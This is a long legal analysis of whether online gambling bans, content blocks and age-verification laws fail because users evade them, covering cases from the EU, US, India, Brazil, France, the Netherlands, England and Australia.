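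The holder of the German monopoly was also advertising its lotteries intensively, stressing the social, cultural and sporting causes that the profits paid for. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in *Stoß* that a national judge could properly conclude from findings like these that the monopoly no longer served its purpose. The title of its press release, *The public monopoly of the organisation of sporting bets and lotteries* (2010), said more bluntly that the monopoly did not fight the dangers of gambling consistently.

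Germany could not excuse the inconsistency by saying that the federal government controlled gambling machines while the states ran the betting monopoly, because the two levels of government had to coordinate. According to The Journal of Regulation, the Court held in *Winner Wetten* that a country cannot keep applying an inconsistent monopoly law for a transitional period while it drafts a better one.

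These rulings put a state monopoly in an awkward position. To draw gamblers away from illegal sites, it has to offer something they want. The Court accepted that this might mean a wide range of games, some advertising and new ways to play, and allowed a "policy of controlled expansion". But the advertising could only steer people who already wanted to gamble towards the legal supplier. It could not make gambling look glamorous or virtuous, or entice people with large jackpots.

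In EU law, a government can cite illegal offshore betting as a reason to expand its own gambling supply, but a bookmaker can hardly ever cite it as a reason to strike down a ban. Later cases have made such challenges slightly easier. CMS's *ECJ rulings attempt to strike balance in EU gambling sector*, a law firm's commentary, describes *Admiral Casinos* (2016) as a more nuanced reading of the consistency condition. In that case, the Court told national judges to consider a law's effects after its adoption as well as its original aim, which lets a challenger present figures showing that a restriction has failed.

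### Following the money in the United States

In the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006, the US Congress found that "traditional law enforcement mechanisms are often inadequate" against online gambling, especially when it crosses borders. Congress also found that people paid for online gambling mainly with cards and wire transfers.

The Act therefore targets payments rather than players. A gambling business commits a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, if it knowingly accepts a payment for an online bet that is illegal where the bettor or the business is. Banks and card companies do not commit that crime by handling the money, but the Act directed the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules requiring financial firms to identify and block such payments.

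This allows a ban to be enforced through the payment system. Suppose someone in Hawaii, where nearly all gambling is illegal, opens an account with a site in the Caribbean. The Honolulu police can do little about the site, but the customer's card issuer is an American company that could lose its licence. If it declines the payment, the customer cannot place the bet, wherever the server is. However, a bank can block only the payments it recognises, and a site may disguise its payments or take money that never passes through a bank. According to Shorey, regulators also postponed the deadline for complying with the payment rules from December 2009 to June 2010, after groups representing poker players, horse racing and greyhound racing petitioned them.

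A trade association whose members included gambling sites run from outside the country sued to block the Act. Quimbee's *Interactive Media Entertainment & Gaming Association, Inc. v. Gonzales*, a summary of the first ruling, describes the members as businesses that were lawful where they operated but did not check whether a bet was legal where the customer placed it. The trial court dismissed the case, and the association appealed.

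In *Interactive Media Entertainment & Gaming Ass'n v. Attorney General* (2009), Judge Dolores Sloviter, writing for a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the association's appeal. The association mainly argued that the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act was too vague to obey because sites often cannot tell where a customer is, and so cannot know which state's law applies. Judge Sloviter replied that a law is vague when people cannot tell which fact matters, not when that fact is sometimes hard to prove. Here the relevant fact was clearly the physical location of the bettor or the business.

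*Third Circuit Upholds Online Gambling Ban* (Duffy, 2009) reports a harder case raised by the association's lawyer, Stephen Saltzburg. In his example, a gambler in a state that bans all gambling places a bet with a company in a country that allows it. Saltzburg argued that if that country's law treats the bet as taking place there, nobody can know as a matter of law where it happened. The judges answered that any uncertainty came from the law of the gambler's state, because the Act itself made no gambling illegal.

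The court also rejected the remaining arguments. The Act plainly covered foreign sites, because a country may regulate conduct abroad that causes harm at home. The constitutional right to privacy that protects sexual conduct in the home did not extend to gambling there, and accepting money for an illegal bet was not speech.

That last point explains why the association did not argue on appeal that gamblers would get around the Act. A restriction on payments that does not affect speech or another fundamental right needs only a rational basis. Congress's basis was clear from the Act itself, since it had seen that ordinary policing was failing and chose to restrict payments instead.

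### Horse racing and the World Trade Organization

The association had also invoked a World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling on older American laws against remote betting. Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean country with an online gambling industry, had complained that these laws broke a US promise to open its market in recreational services. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest panel of judges, agreed. It then considered the trade treaty's exception for measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order.

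The United States won most of the argument here. It said that remote gambling carried particular risks of money laundering, fraud, compulsive play and betting by children. A lower panel had held that the laws were not necessary because the United States had refused to negotiate with Antigua about less restrictive options, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding and accepted the laws as necessary.

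The United States still lost, because a country that relies on the exception must not apply its measures in a discriminatory way. A federal statute, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races across state lines, and the government had not shown that it held foreign and American companies to the same rule. This made it hard to justify keeping Antiguan companies out on the ground that betting by telephone or computer was dangerous.

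Germany's casinos weakened its defense at the EU's Court of Justice in a similar way, although the legal tests differ. The WTO was concerned with discrimination against foreigners, not with whether the policy as a whole made sense. The consequences differed more, because a WTO ruling does not strike down an American statute, but a country that ignores one risks trade retaliation. The trial court in the association's case rejected the claims based on US treaty obligations, and the payment law stayed in force.

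### India and the 2,000 apps

India's Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act 2025 goes further than the American law by banning all online games played for real money, whether they depend on skill or chance. It took effect on 1 May 2026. Challengers argue, among other things, that a complete ban violates the right to carry on a trade, because it covers games such as rummy and poker that Indian operators have long defended as games of skill. SahilOnline's *SC to hear pleas challenging new online gaming law* (2026) carries a news agency report that the Supreme Court agreed on 5 August to give the petitions a final hearing.

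The companies already lost a related challenge in May 2026, when India's Supreme Court upheld bans in Tamil Nadu and Karnataka. The court refused to reconsider in October, according to *Supreme Court of India Dismisses Junglee Games Review Petitions* (Tupikova, 2026). Those rulings concern state laws, so they do not decide whether the national Act is valid, but the challengers will presumably have to explain how the Act differs from those laws.

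Gaming companies also argue that by closing Indian sites, the Act will push their customers to offshore ones that ignore Indian rules and pay no Indian tax. At the August hearing a campaign group, the Centre for Accountability and Systemic Change, said it had given the court and the government a list of 2,000 apps that were offering betting and gambling in India despite the law. The group wanted the court to order the government to shut them down. A gaming company could cite the same list as proof that the ban had failed. The list is only an allegation so far. The government had not replied to it by the hearing, and a count of apps does not show how many people use them.

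Suppose that 1,000 people play on domestic sites and 20 of them, or 2%, develop a serious gambling problem each year. A ban makes 600 of the players stop, and the other 400 move offshore. If offshore sites are twice as dangerous, 16 of the 400 develop a problem, and the ban prevents four cases. If they are three times as dangerous, 24 do, and the ban adds four cases. The ban causes more problems than it prevents when the share of players who move, multiplied by how many times as dangerous the new sites are, is more than one. The result is even worse if most of the people who move were already gambling too much.

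A challenger who shows only that many people still gamble has not shown that the ban does harm. The share of play on unlicensed sites is better evidence, but regulators can measure it by players or by money, and the two results may differ widely if a few heavy gamblers account for much of the spending. Neither measures how dangerous the unlicensed sites are. A court that defers to the legislature is unlikely to weigh this evidence, and one that applies proportionality might do so only at the final balancing stage.

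Brazil may produce the next ruling. An executive order banned online betting and gaming there (Dawson, 2026, *Supreme Federal Court sets date for Brazil online gambling hearing*). At the Supreme Federal Court's hearing in early November, officials defended the ban and football clubs warned of financial losses (Mitic, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court Reviews Arguments Over Betting Ban*). The clubs' warning is an argument against the ban, but it also suggests that the ban can be enforced, since clubs would lose little if betting companies could ignore it. By 10 November, the court had frozen all lawsuits against the ban until it decides whether the measure is constitutional (Johnny K., 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court Suspends Betting Ban Lawsuits*).

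### Germany gives up a ban it was allowed to keep

The Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that Germany could, in principle, prohibit all gambling over the internet, but the German states later gave up most of their ban. A new treaty among them took effect in July 2021 and let companies apply for licences to offer online slot machines and poker, with limits that include a cap on monthly deposits. The states largely relied on an argument that bookmakers had made in court for years, that Germans were already playing on unlicensed sites and would be safer on supervised ones.

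The 2010 rulings allowed Germany to replace its ban with licensing, because the Court had left each government to decide whether a ban was wise. Legislators can give the movement of players to offshore sites as much weight as they like, without waiting for proof of it. But Germany's licensed sites now compete with foreign ones that have no deposit cap, so a player who reaches the limit has the same reason to go offshore that every player had under the ban.

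## Must a block on foreign content stop everyone?

The bookmakers who called national gambling bans pointless were making a narrow version of an argument American lawyers had in the 1990s, over whether a country can apply its own law to material that reaches its people through the internet. Courts later faced a more practical question. When a judge orders a company to keep foreign material out of a country, some people will still get to it, and courts had to consider how many could do so before the order was not worth making.

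### The quarrel over borders

Johnson and Post (1996) argued in *Law And Borders* that government efforts to control electronic information at the border were "likely to prove futile", at least in countries that wanted a share of global commerce. They said there was too much traffic for officials to inspect, and anyone determined to reach a forbidden site could reconfigure the connection to appear to be somewhere else. They thought banking and securities regulators would probably fail too.

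Johnson and Post also argued that national control was illegitimate. If Minnesota could regulate a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans could open it, Singapore and Iraq could regulate American sites on the same ground, and every web page would fall under every country's law. A government that wanted to keep particular material from its citizens would have to cut itself off from the network or impose its will on all of it. They proposed that states treat cyberspace as a separate place and mostly defer to the rules its users made.

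In *Against Cyberanarchy*, Goldsmith (1998) accepted that a state can seldom punish a foreign publisher with no staff or assets on its territory. But the state can make the publisher's material harder or more expensive to reach by acting against people and equipment within its borders, such as internet providers and users. Some people still crack safes or use fake IDs to get into bars, but few would call the laws against these acts useless. "Regulation need not be perfect to be effective," he wrote. He argued that it only has to make an activity difficult or expensive enough to reduce it to a level the state can accept.

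That reply is right but incomplete, because it lets the regulator decide what level is acceptable. Goldsmith said that the costs of control were still an unresolved empirical question, and that he was not considering whether free speech guarantees might forbid a particular rule. A court reviewing a block has to consider both questions.

Goldsmith's argument about spillover was stronger. In December 1995 the Bavarian justice ministry threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American online service, over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not block the groups in Germany alone, so it cut them off for its customers worldwide. Sceptics cited this as proof that one country's law would govern everyone. Goldsmith pointed out that the company then gave its German users filtering software and began looking for a way to filter in Germany only. Better filtering by location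 removed much of companies' excuse for not complying and much of other countries' reason to complain.

*Of Elephants, Mice, and Privacy* (Swire, 1998) offered a way to tell when each side would be right. Elephants are large organisations with major operations in a country, which cannot hide and will probably have to obey its laws. Mice are small and mobile, like a pornography site that reopens the day after its host shuts it down. *Elephants and mice revisited* (Swire, 2005) added that it is hard to stop one mouse and that there are usually more. Swire thought the early internet pioneers had mice in mind when they predicted that national law would fail.

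### Yahoo! and the 70% estimate

In April 2000 the League Against Racism and Antisemitism (LICRA) and the French Union of Jewish Students sued Yahoo!, a large company, in Paris because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on its American auction site. Displaying such objects is an offence under the French penal code. On 22 May Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered the company to take all necessary measures to "dissuade and make impossible" any access to the auctions from France.

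Yahoo! replied that no technology could do this, and the judge appointed three experts to find out. They were François Wallon, Ben Laurie and Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols. The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) sets out their calculation. The French association of internet providers told the experts that 20.57% of its members' connections used addresses that nobody could identify as French, which left about 79% that could be. A survey had found that 87% of people who went online from home used one of the association's members. Multiplying the two figures gives 69%, and the experts settled on 70%.

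Most of the remaining 30% were unidentifiable by accident. AOL routed its French customers through a network that made them appear to be in Virginia, and large companies' internal networks had a similar effect. Some users hid on purpose by using "anonymizer" sites that replaced their address with another.

Wallon and Laurie proposed that Yahoo! ask visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality on their honour. They estimated that combining these declarations with address checks would filter close to 90% of French visitors. Address checks alone would identify about 70%, so two-thirds of the remaining visitors would have to tell the truth, and the experts cited no evidence that they would. Cerf disagreed with relying on declarations. He wrote that people could lie, that many deleted the cookies that would record their answers, and that users all over the world would have to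 answer a question required only by a French court.

Yahoo! relied heavily on Cerf's note. The judge answered that Cerf had approved the report's figures at the hearing, and that in his note he had denied only that anyone could locate users with reliability well above 70%.

Gomez found better evidence in the company's own conduct. Yahoo! already showed French-language advertisements to visitors from France. If its methods of locating them were as crude as it claimed, it was wasting its money or misleading its advertisers. It also asked buyers for a delivery address, so it could stop a delivery to France even when it had misjudged the buyer's location. And it already banned listings for human organs, drugs, cigarettes and live animals, so banning Nazi objects too would cost it very little. He gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

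The May order had required Yahoo! to make access impossible. In November the judge accepted measures expected to stop about 90%, without saying that he had changed the standard. His best argument, about delivery addresses, covers only sales, although the offence lay in displaying the objects. The 90% estimate also applied only to the auctions. For pages denying the Holocaust, the experts could offer nothing beyond the basic 70%, and they warned that even this might not last because users were becoming more concerned with protecting their privacy.

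Yahoo! had also argued that no American court would enforce the order. Gomez held that difficulty enforcing his decision in the United States could not by itself deprive him of jurisdiction. The plaintiffs wanted him to make the subsidiary, Yahoo! France, cut its links to the parent's sites until the parent complied. He declined to decide that request in summary proceedings.

### What the American courts did

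Yahoo! did not pursue an appeal in France. In December 2000 it asked a federal court in California to declare the orders unenforceable, and in November 2001 the court did so, holding that the First Amendment barred enforcement in the United States. An appeals panel reversed that ruling in August 2004 because the California court had no jurisdiction over the French organisations, according to a list of the rulings kept by the EFF, a digital rights group.

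Eleven Ninth Circuit judges then reheard the appeal in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'antisemitisme* (2006). Eight thought that the California court had jurisdiction, but three of those eight thought the dispute was not ready for decision. Together with the three judges who found no jurisdiction, they made a majority for dismissing the case. Yahoo! therefore lost the declaration it had won, and the appeal court never decided whether the First Amendment protected it from the French orders.

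Judge William Fletcher, writing for the three judges who thought the case premature, said it was "exceedingly unlikely" that Yahoo! would ever pay the fine, because American courts do not enforce penalties that foreign courts impose, whether or not the case involves speech. He also thought the Paris court would probably accept less than literal compliance, since it had found that Yahoo! France complied "in large measure" and had asked little more of it.

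In early 2001 Yahoo! banned auctions of items that could promote groups known for racial hatred. It always maintained that it did this for its own reasons. The trial judge still found a copy of *Mein Kampf* on sale, along with stamps and coins bearing swastikas. But the French groups declared that Yahoo! was in substantial compliance, and in nearly five years they never went back to ask for a penalty. If Yahoo! was telling the truth about its motives, the case is weak evidence that such orders work. Otherwise, Yahoo! removed most of the offending goods from its American website because of a foreign judgment that nobody could collect on.

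### A block that "seriously discourages"

Film pirates are small and hard to catch, so the film industry went after the internet providers that carried their sites. In 2011 two film companies asked a Vienna court to make UPC Telekabel, a large Austrian provider, block kino.to, a site that offered their films without permission. The court ordered the block and specified the methods. An appeal court upheld the block but let UPC choose how to carry it out.

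UPC objected that users could get round every available blocking method and that some methods cost too much. The Austrian Supreme Court referred the dispute to the EU Court of Justice, even though German police had by then shut the site down. One of its questions was whether a court could order specific measures that were expensive and easy to circumvent "without any special technical knowledge".

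The CJEU's *UPC Telekabel v Constantin Film* (2014) did not answer that question, because the Court first considered an order that let the provider choose the method and found it acceptable. The Court conceded that a way to end piracy completely might not exist, and added that nothing in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights suggests that copyright must have absolute protection. A provider therefore cannot defeat a block by showing that it is imperfect, though a film company has no right to a perfect one.

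The Court held that the measures must not needlessly cut users off from lawful information, and that they must prevent unauthorised access or at least have the effect of "making it difficult to achieve and of seriously discouraging" the provider's customers. The provider escapes a penalty if it shows that it took all reasonable steps. The film companies did not have to prove that any UPC customer had visited the site, because such orders are meant to prevent infringement as well as to stop it.

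The formula contains no percentage, but it does suggest an answer to the question the Court skipped, since a barrier that anyone can get past without technical knowledge does little to seriously discourage users. It is less clear about what users must find difficult. The judgment refers to access to the protected works. If a provider blocks one of twenty sites carrying a film, that site becomes harder to reach, but access to the film may hardly change.

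### The Pirate Bay in the Netherlands

Dutch courts had already faced this problem. The Pirate Bay was a website that helped people find and share files, many of them pirated, through a system called BitTorrent. *Court Orders ISPs to Block End-User Access to The Pirate Bay* (Arnbak, 2012) reports that in January 2012 the District Court of The Hague ordered the internet providers Ziggo and XS4ALL to block the site. The order sensibly let BREIN, a foundation that protects the Dutch copyright industry, notify the providers directly of any new addresses that might lead to it.

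Both providers appealed, and on 28 January 2014 the Court of Justice, The Hague, ruled for them in *Ziggo v BREIN*. It held that BREIN had to prove the block was effective and had not done so. The court found that, without that proof, the block interfered disproportionately with the providers' freedom to do business, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes in its summary.

The two sides disagreed about how the block had affected file-sharing. Research by TNO, a Dutch scientific institute, persuaded the court that infringement had not fallen, according to DutchNews' *Appeal court tears up Pirate Bay ban for Ziggo, XS4ALL* (2014). *Dutch court lifts 'ineffective' Pirate Bay ban* (2014) quotes the court's statement that subscribers "mainly use proxies or resort to other torrent sites". Proxies are intermediary sites that let users reach The Pirate Bay by fetching its blocked pages for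 them. Weaver (2014), in *The Pirate Bay no longer subject to internet block*, adds that a University of Amsterdam institute had found more illegal downloading after the block than before.

DutchNews reports that the judges accepted BREIN's point that some people had stopped downloading, but held that BREIN had not shown that those people caused more than a minor part of the damage. They called BREIN's arguments "highly speculative".

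A rise in downloading after a block does not show that the block had no effect, because downloading might have risen faster without it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare customers of the blocking providers with similar customers of providers that did not have to block. The evidence that users had switched to other sites and proxies is more damaging to BREIN's case, because it explains why total downloading would stay the same.

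But the ruling depended even more on what the judges chose to measure. According to *Dutch Court finds Pirate Bay blocking disproportionate*, a report by the digital rights group EDRi, they looked at all infringement through BitTorrent rather than only the part that The Pirate Bay had made possible. Suppose 100 of a provider's customers used The Pirate Bay before the block. Afterwards, 20 still reach it through a proxy, 65 use a different site and 15 give up. Visits to The Pirate Bay have fallen by 80%, but piracy has fallen by only 15%, or less if the 15 who gave up were light users. Both figures are correct, but the first supports keeping the block and the second supports lifting it.

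The CJEU decided the Austrian case two months after the Dutch appeal ruling. In 2015 the Dutch Supreme Court relied on that decision to hold that the appeal judges had applied the wrong test. It also asked the CJEU whether The Pirate Bay itself infringed copyright, given that the files were stored on its users' computers, not its own. The CJEU answered in 2017 that the site's operators could be infringing. The Dutch Supreme Court then set the 2014 judgment aside, and in 2020 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered the block again.

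None of this refuted the finding that users had moved elsewhere, but the higher courts made that finding much less important. They had a good reason, which Justice White had seen in the lottery case. If the existence of other pirate sites were a defence, it would protect every site, and rights holders could never begin with any of them. The drawback of the rule is that a court may keep in place a block that barely changes the total amount of piracy, while all of the provider's customers remain subject to the filter.

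### The English answer

English judges had accepted from the start that a block need not stop everyone. In 2011 film studios asked the High Court to make BT, the country's largest internet provider, block Newzbin2, a members' site that indexed pirated films. BT argued that its customers would get round the block. Mr Justice Arnold replied that the order would be justified even if it kept out only a minority of them.

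He also looked at what evasion would cost. Newzbin2's users already paid for membership and for access to the network that stored the files. If they also had to pay to get round the block, the price of piracy would move closer to the price of buying the film. This is a small, testable version of Goldsmith's argument. It is strongest where the pirates charge for their service and weaker against a free site like The Pirate Bay, where users can get round a block with a free proxy and a little time.

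The *Cartier* case of 2014 extended blocking from copyright to trade marks. Cartier and other luxury brands wanted the main providers to block websites that sold counterfeits. The providers relied on the Dutch appeal ruling, which still stood at the time. Arnold declined to follow it. He considered a block effective if it seriously discouraged people from visiting the target site, and the brands did not have to show that it would reduce counterfeiting overall. He also had traffic figures showing that visits from Britain to pirate sites had fallen sharply after earlier blocks.

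Those figures are good evidence on his question but poor evidence on the Dutch one, because they count visits to the blocked sites, not purchases of fake watches. He still gave the wider effect some weight, because he considered a block's likely benefit when deciding whether it was proportionate.

In 2018, the UK Supreme Court held in the same litigation that the brands, rather than the providers, must pay the cost of carrying out such orders. This gives rights holders a reason to stop asking for blocks that do not work, which may prevent weak orders better than relying on a judge to predict how users will behave.

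### When evasion becomes a reason for a wider order

Regulators have also used the evasion argument, saying that because people can get round a national block, the company should remove the material everywhere. Utah's legislature reasoned similarly when it made pornography sites responsible for visitors who disguise their location.

A person in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. Google removed such links from its European sites but not from google.com. It later offered to also hide them from anyone searching from the country where the person lived. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, rejected the offer as inadequate, partly because users could disguise their location, and fined the company €100,000 in 2016.

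Google challenged the fine, and in *Google v. CNIL* (2019) the CJEU held that EU law did not require it to remove the links worldwide. The company had to remove them from its results across the EU and, where necessary, take measures that prevented users there from reaching them or at least seriously discouraged them from doing so. The court had used almost the same wording in the Austrian piracy case in 2014, when it allowed an imperfect block despite a provider's objection to any block at all. In Google's case the standard favored the company, because if serious discouragement is enough, the fact that some users can still reach the links does not prove that the order must apply worldwide.

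The Court held that EU law neither required nor forbade worldwide removal, and that a national authority could still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information. Andrew Keane Woods, a law professor, had argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that no established doctrine of deference between states prohibits global takedown requests. On this view, a court that refuses one is exercising restraint rather than obeying a rule.

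An Australian judge exercised that restraint in 2024. That April, police in Sydney charged a 16-year-old boy with stabbing a bishop during a livestreamed church service, and video of the attack spread on X, formerly Twitter. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to remove 65 posts, but X blocked them only for users in Australia. The Commissioner objected that Australians could still see the posts through a VPN, and asked the Federal Court to make X hide them from everyone.

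The Australian statute required X to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure removal. In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp.*, Justice Geoffrey Kennett accepted that hiding the posts worldwide would be reasonable in one sense, since it would do more to keep them from Australians. But he refused to extend a temporary injunction because, on the Commissioner's reading, Australia would be deciding what people in every other country could see on X, and he did not think Parliament had meant "reasonable" to reach that far. The Commissioner dropped the case in June.

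Johnson and Post warned in 1996 that governments would have to choose between isolating themselves and imposing their rules on the whole network. They thought that blocking by location would fail and so could not spare governments this choice. Some users do get around such blocks. Judges in Luxembourg and Sydney knew this, but still preferred a national block to an order covering the whole world.

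Kennett also had undisputed expert evidence that an American court would be very unlikely to enforce the order the Commissioner wanted. Yahoo! had made the same point in Paris in 2000, but Gomez did not consider it an obstacle to his jurisdiction. Kennett saw it as a reason to hesitate before making the order at all. X had already blocked the posts in Australia, so a worldwide order that it could safely ignore in the United States might have added very little.

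## Do online age limits fall because minors can get round them?

An age limit is harder to run than a block on foreign content, which treats everyone in the country alike, because a website has to let adults in and keep children out, usually without seeing either. Some children will get past any check by borrowing a parent's card or finding a site that doesn't check ages. American courts have argued since 1989 about how this affects a law's validity. Governments defending harsher laws and challengers attacking them have both cited evasion, and each side has won some cases and lost others.

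### Disobedient teenagers and "dial-a-porn"

In the 1980s Americans could pay to hear recorded sexual messages by telephone. One service in New York City took six to seven million calls a month. In 1983 Congress made it a crime to supply the messages to anyone under 18, and told the Federal Communications Commission to work out how sellers should screen callers.

The agency's first rule allowed the messages only between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. or to callers who paid by credit card. An appeals court threw out the time limit because it shut out adults by day while any child could still call at night. The agency then let sellers send adults access codes by post, but the court objected that the agency had not properly considered blocking calls at the customer's end. The third version added scrambled messages, which callers could understand only with a device that shops would sell to adults. In January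 1988 the court accepted this package as a feasible and effective way to protect children. Three months later Congress replaced it with a ban on indecent commercial messages for everyone.

In the Supreme Court's *Sable Communications of California, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989), the government defended a total ban on indecent commercial phone messages by arguing that minors would get round anything less. The Court applied strict scrutiny, so the government had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive means. Justice Byron White found no evidence that children would evade the agency's rules in any number, and nobody had tried the rules for long enough to produce much evidence. In the best testimony on the question, a federal prosecutor had told Congress that access codes and screening would nearly eliminate calls from minors, though he conceded that they were not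 foolproof.

White accepted that no method might ever be foolproof. But he reasoned that if only "a few of the most enterprising and disobedient young people" would get through, Congress could not ban the messages for every adult to stop them. All nine justices agreed on this point.

Justice Antonin Scalia also agreed, but he noted that the Court was making a value judgment. On the same record, he wrote, it could have found the agency's rules inadequate because some children would get through, and the ban therefore narrowly tailored. He thought the number of evaders a reasonable person would tolerate depended on how bad the material was. Scalia was right that the evidence alone could not settle this. Even under the strictest test, a judge has to decide how much evasion is too much, and the Court gave no figure in *Sable*.

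### A footnote in 1997

The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to send "indecent" or "patently offensive" material to minors online. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the Supreme Court (1997) again applied strict scrutiny and held that these provisions violated the First Amendment. Senders had no effective way to find out the age of people reading their emails or using a chat room, so they could obey the Act only by censoring what they said to adults. The government had not explained why a milder rule, such as making senders label their material so parents could screen it out, would work less well.

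The American Library Association and other challengers also argued that the Act could not be effective because so much explicit material came from overseas. They said the trial court had agreed with them on the facts.

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in a footnote that the argument about foreign websites raised difficult issues about how far Congress had meant the Act to apply abroad, and how far it could. He found it "unnecessary to address those issues to dispose of this case." The Court in *Reno* therefore neither accepted nor rejected the claim that foreign websites make a national ban unconstitutional.

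The challengers had relied on *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. Hialeah*, a 1993 decision against a Florida city that banned ritual animal sacrifice but chose to let people kill animals for many other reasons. Before deciding whether that case helped them, a court would have to settle whether the 1996 Act applied to, say, a website in Amsterdam. If it did, Congress had left nothing out, and the only problem was that American prosecutors would struggle to catch the owner. If it did not, Congress had left foreign websites out of the law, much as Hialeah had left other killings out of its ban.

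### Why foreign sites counted against the next law

Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), which covered only websites that published for profit. A site that posted material "harmful to minors" faced a $50,000 fine, and its owner faced six months in prison. A defendant could avoid conviction by proving that it had required a credit card, an adult access code or some other reasonable age check.

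The challengers proposed an alternative to COPA, filtering software that blocks explicit pages. Parents could install it on a home computer or ask their internet provider to switch it on. Partly because of foreign websites, the justices found that the government had not proved filters less effective than COPA, so they left the order blocking the law in place.

In the Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), Justice Anthony Kennedy cited a witness's estimate that 40% of the material harmful to minors came from overseas. The Child Online Protection Act (COPA) did nothing to keep children from that material, whereas a filter could block foreign pages as easily as American ones. Kennedy added that if the Court upheld COPA, American sites could move abroad, and the law would then reach even less. He also noted that some minors had their own credit cards.

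Kennedy did not think it was enough that COPA would stop some of the material. Under strict scrutiny, he wrote, a court compares a restriction with the alternatives rather than asking whether it adds something to the existing rules, because any restriction on speech could pass that test.

The foreign material counted against COPA only because filters could block it. If the only alternative had been another American criminal statute, neither law would have reached the overseas sites, and the 40% figure would not have been a reason to prefer either.

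COPA had also created a commission to study ways of protecting children, and the commission's findings helped the challengers. It rated the effectiveness of filters run by internet providers at 7.4 and filters on home computers at 6.5, compared with 5.9 for checks through an adult identification service and 5.5 for credit card checks. These ratings did not measure what children saw, but the government had offered no better evidence.

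Four justices dissented. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three of them, objected that filters were already on sale when Congress acted, and children were still finding pornography. The objection is reasonable, since a parent who has not installed a filter may never do so. Kennedy answered that Congress could encourage parents to use filters, and that a court should not assume parents would fail to act.

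### The figures from the 2007 trial

The justices sent the case back because the evidence dated from 1999. After a trial in late 2006, Judge Lowell Reed struck COPA down in March 2007, relying on much fuller evidence about foreign sites and filters.

One expert for the challengers found that 32% of adult membership sites and 58% of free ones came from outside the United States. A statistician testifying for the government sampled pages indexed by Google and MSN and found that 55.8% of the explicit pages in Google's index and 44.4% of those in MSN's were on foreign computers. Reed put the foreign share at about half, and it was growing. The American share of free adult sites fell from 60% in 2001 to 42% in 2006.

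Reed found that filters generally blocked about 95% of sexually explicit material. The weakest product in a *Consumer Reports* test still blocked 88% of pornography. A study of three filters found that they also wrongly blocked acceptable pages, at rates of roughly 5% to 11%. Reed thought this mattered less than missed pornography, since a parent could unblock a page. He found that children would need real technical skill to get round a filter, and that using a proxy would not defeat one that analysed the page itself. The ACLU (2007), the civil liberties group that brought the case, quoted his conclusion that "all but the worst performing filters are far more effective than COPA."

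Whether filters would protect children better than COPA depends on how many explicit pages are hosted abroad and how many families use filters. As a rough calculation, if half of 1,000 explicit pages were abroad, every American site obeyed COPA and no child had a credit card, the law would keep children from 500 pages. A filter would block 950, but only on a computer that had one. Across all homes, filters would therefore block more than the law once about 53% of families used them.

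But when the government's statistician typed popular search terms into search engines, only 12.6% of the explicit pages that came back were foreign. Reed set this result aside because it did not measure how many sites were foreign. It may still be a better guide to what a curious 13-year-old would find, and Reed accepted elsewhere in his findings that people look at only a small part of the web. If about 12% of the material were abroad, a perfectly obeyed COPA would keep children from 880 of the 1,000 pages, and filters would block more only if about 93% of families used them. The government could have made more of this, but children blocked from American sites could start looking at foreign ones, and Kennedy had told courts not to assume that parents would do nothing.

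The government appealed, and in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Mukasey* (2008) the Third Circuit affirmed Reed's judgment, including his finding that less restrictive and equally effective alternatives existed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2009, and COPA never took effect.

### Texas and a different comparison

The Texas law of 2023 resembles COPA. It applies to commercial websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must check visitors' ages using government identification or transaction records, such as mortgage or employment records. A site that does not comply can be fined up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if a minor gets in as a result. At least 21 other states had similar laws by the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in June 2025.

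The trial judge had blocked the law under strict scrutiny, partly because filters would restrict adults less. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the Supreme Court that states may keep children from material that is obscene for them, and may use ordinary means of doing so, such as asking for proof of age. Adults have a right to see the material, he reasoned, but no right to avoid the age check. The burden on adults was therefore incidental, so the Court applied intermediate scrutiny, a milder test.

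Thomas distinguished the earlier cases as concerning outright bans. He argued that COPA let prosecutors charge a site even if it had checked every visitor's age, and left the site to prove its defence at trial. In Texas, the state must prove that the site did not check. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, called COPA a "near-twin" of the Texas law and thought this difference would matter only when a jury could not decide whether a site had checked. Her view of how alike the two laws were is more convincing, but six justices disagreed, and their view is now the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) describes the test applied to the Texas law as less stringent than the one the Court used in 2004.

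Evidence about evasion counted for less under the new test. The challengers argued that filters would protect children better. Thomas was willing to assume that they would, but held that it made no difference. On effectiveness, he had to ask only whether the state's interest would suffer without the law, which is nearly the question Kennedy had expressly refused to ask in 2004.

The 2007 figures lead to a different result when a judge asks Thomas's question. A law that keeps children from 500 of 1,000 pages falls if the judge has to compare it with a filter that blocks 950. If the judge compares the law with no law, 500 is a large improvement, and it hardly matters whether the true figure is 500 or 880. A challenger under intermediate scrutiny would do better to show that the age check burdens many adults for no purpose than that some children get past it.

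The challengers also objected that the Texas law left out search engines and social media, where children often come across pornography. Thomas replied, as the Court had in the TikTok case, that a government may address a problem in parts. He found it reasonable for Texas to treat sites with more sexual material as worse for children, and to exempt search engines because they do not control the sites they link to.

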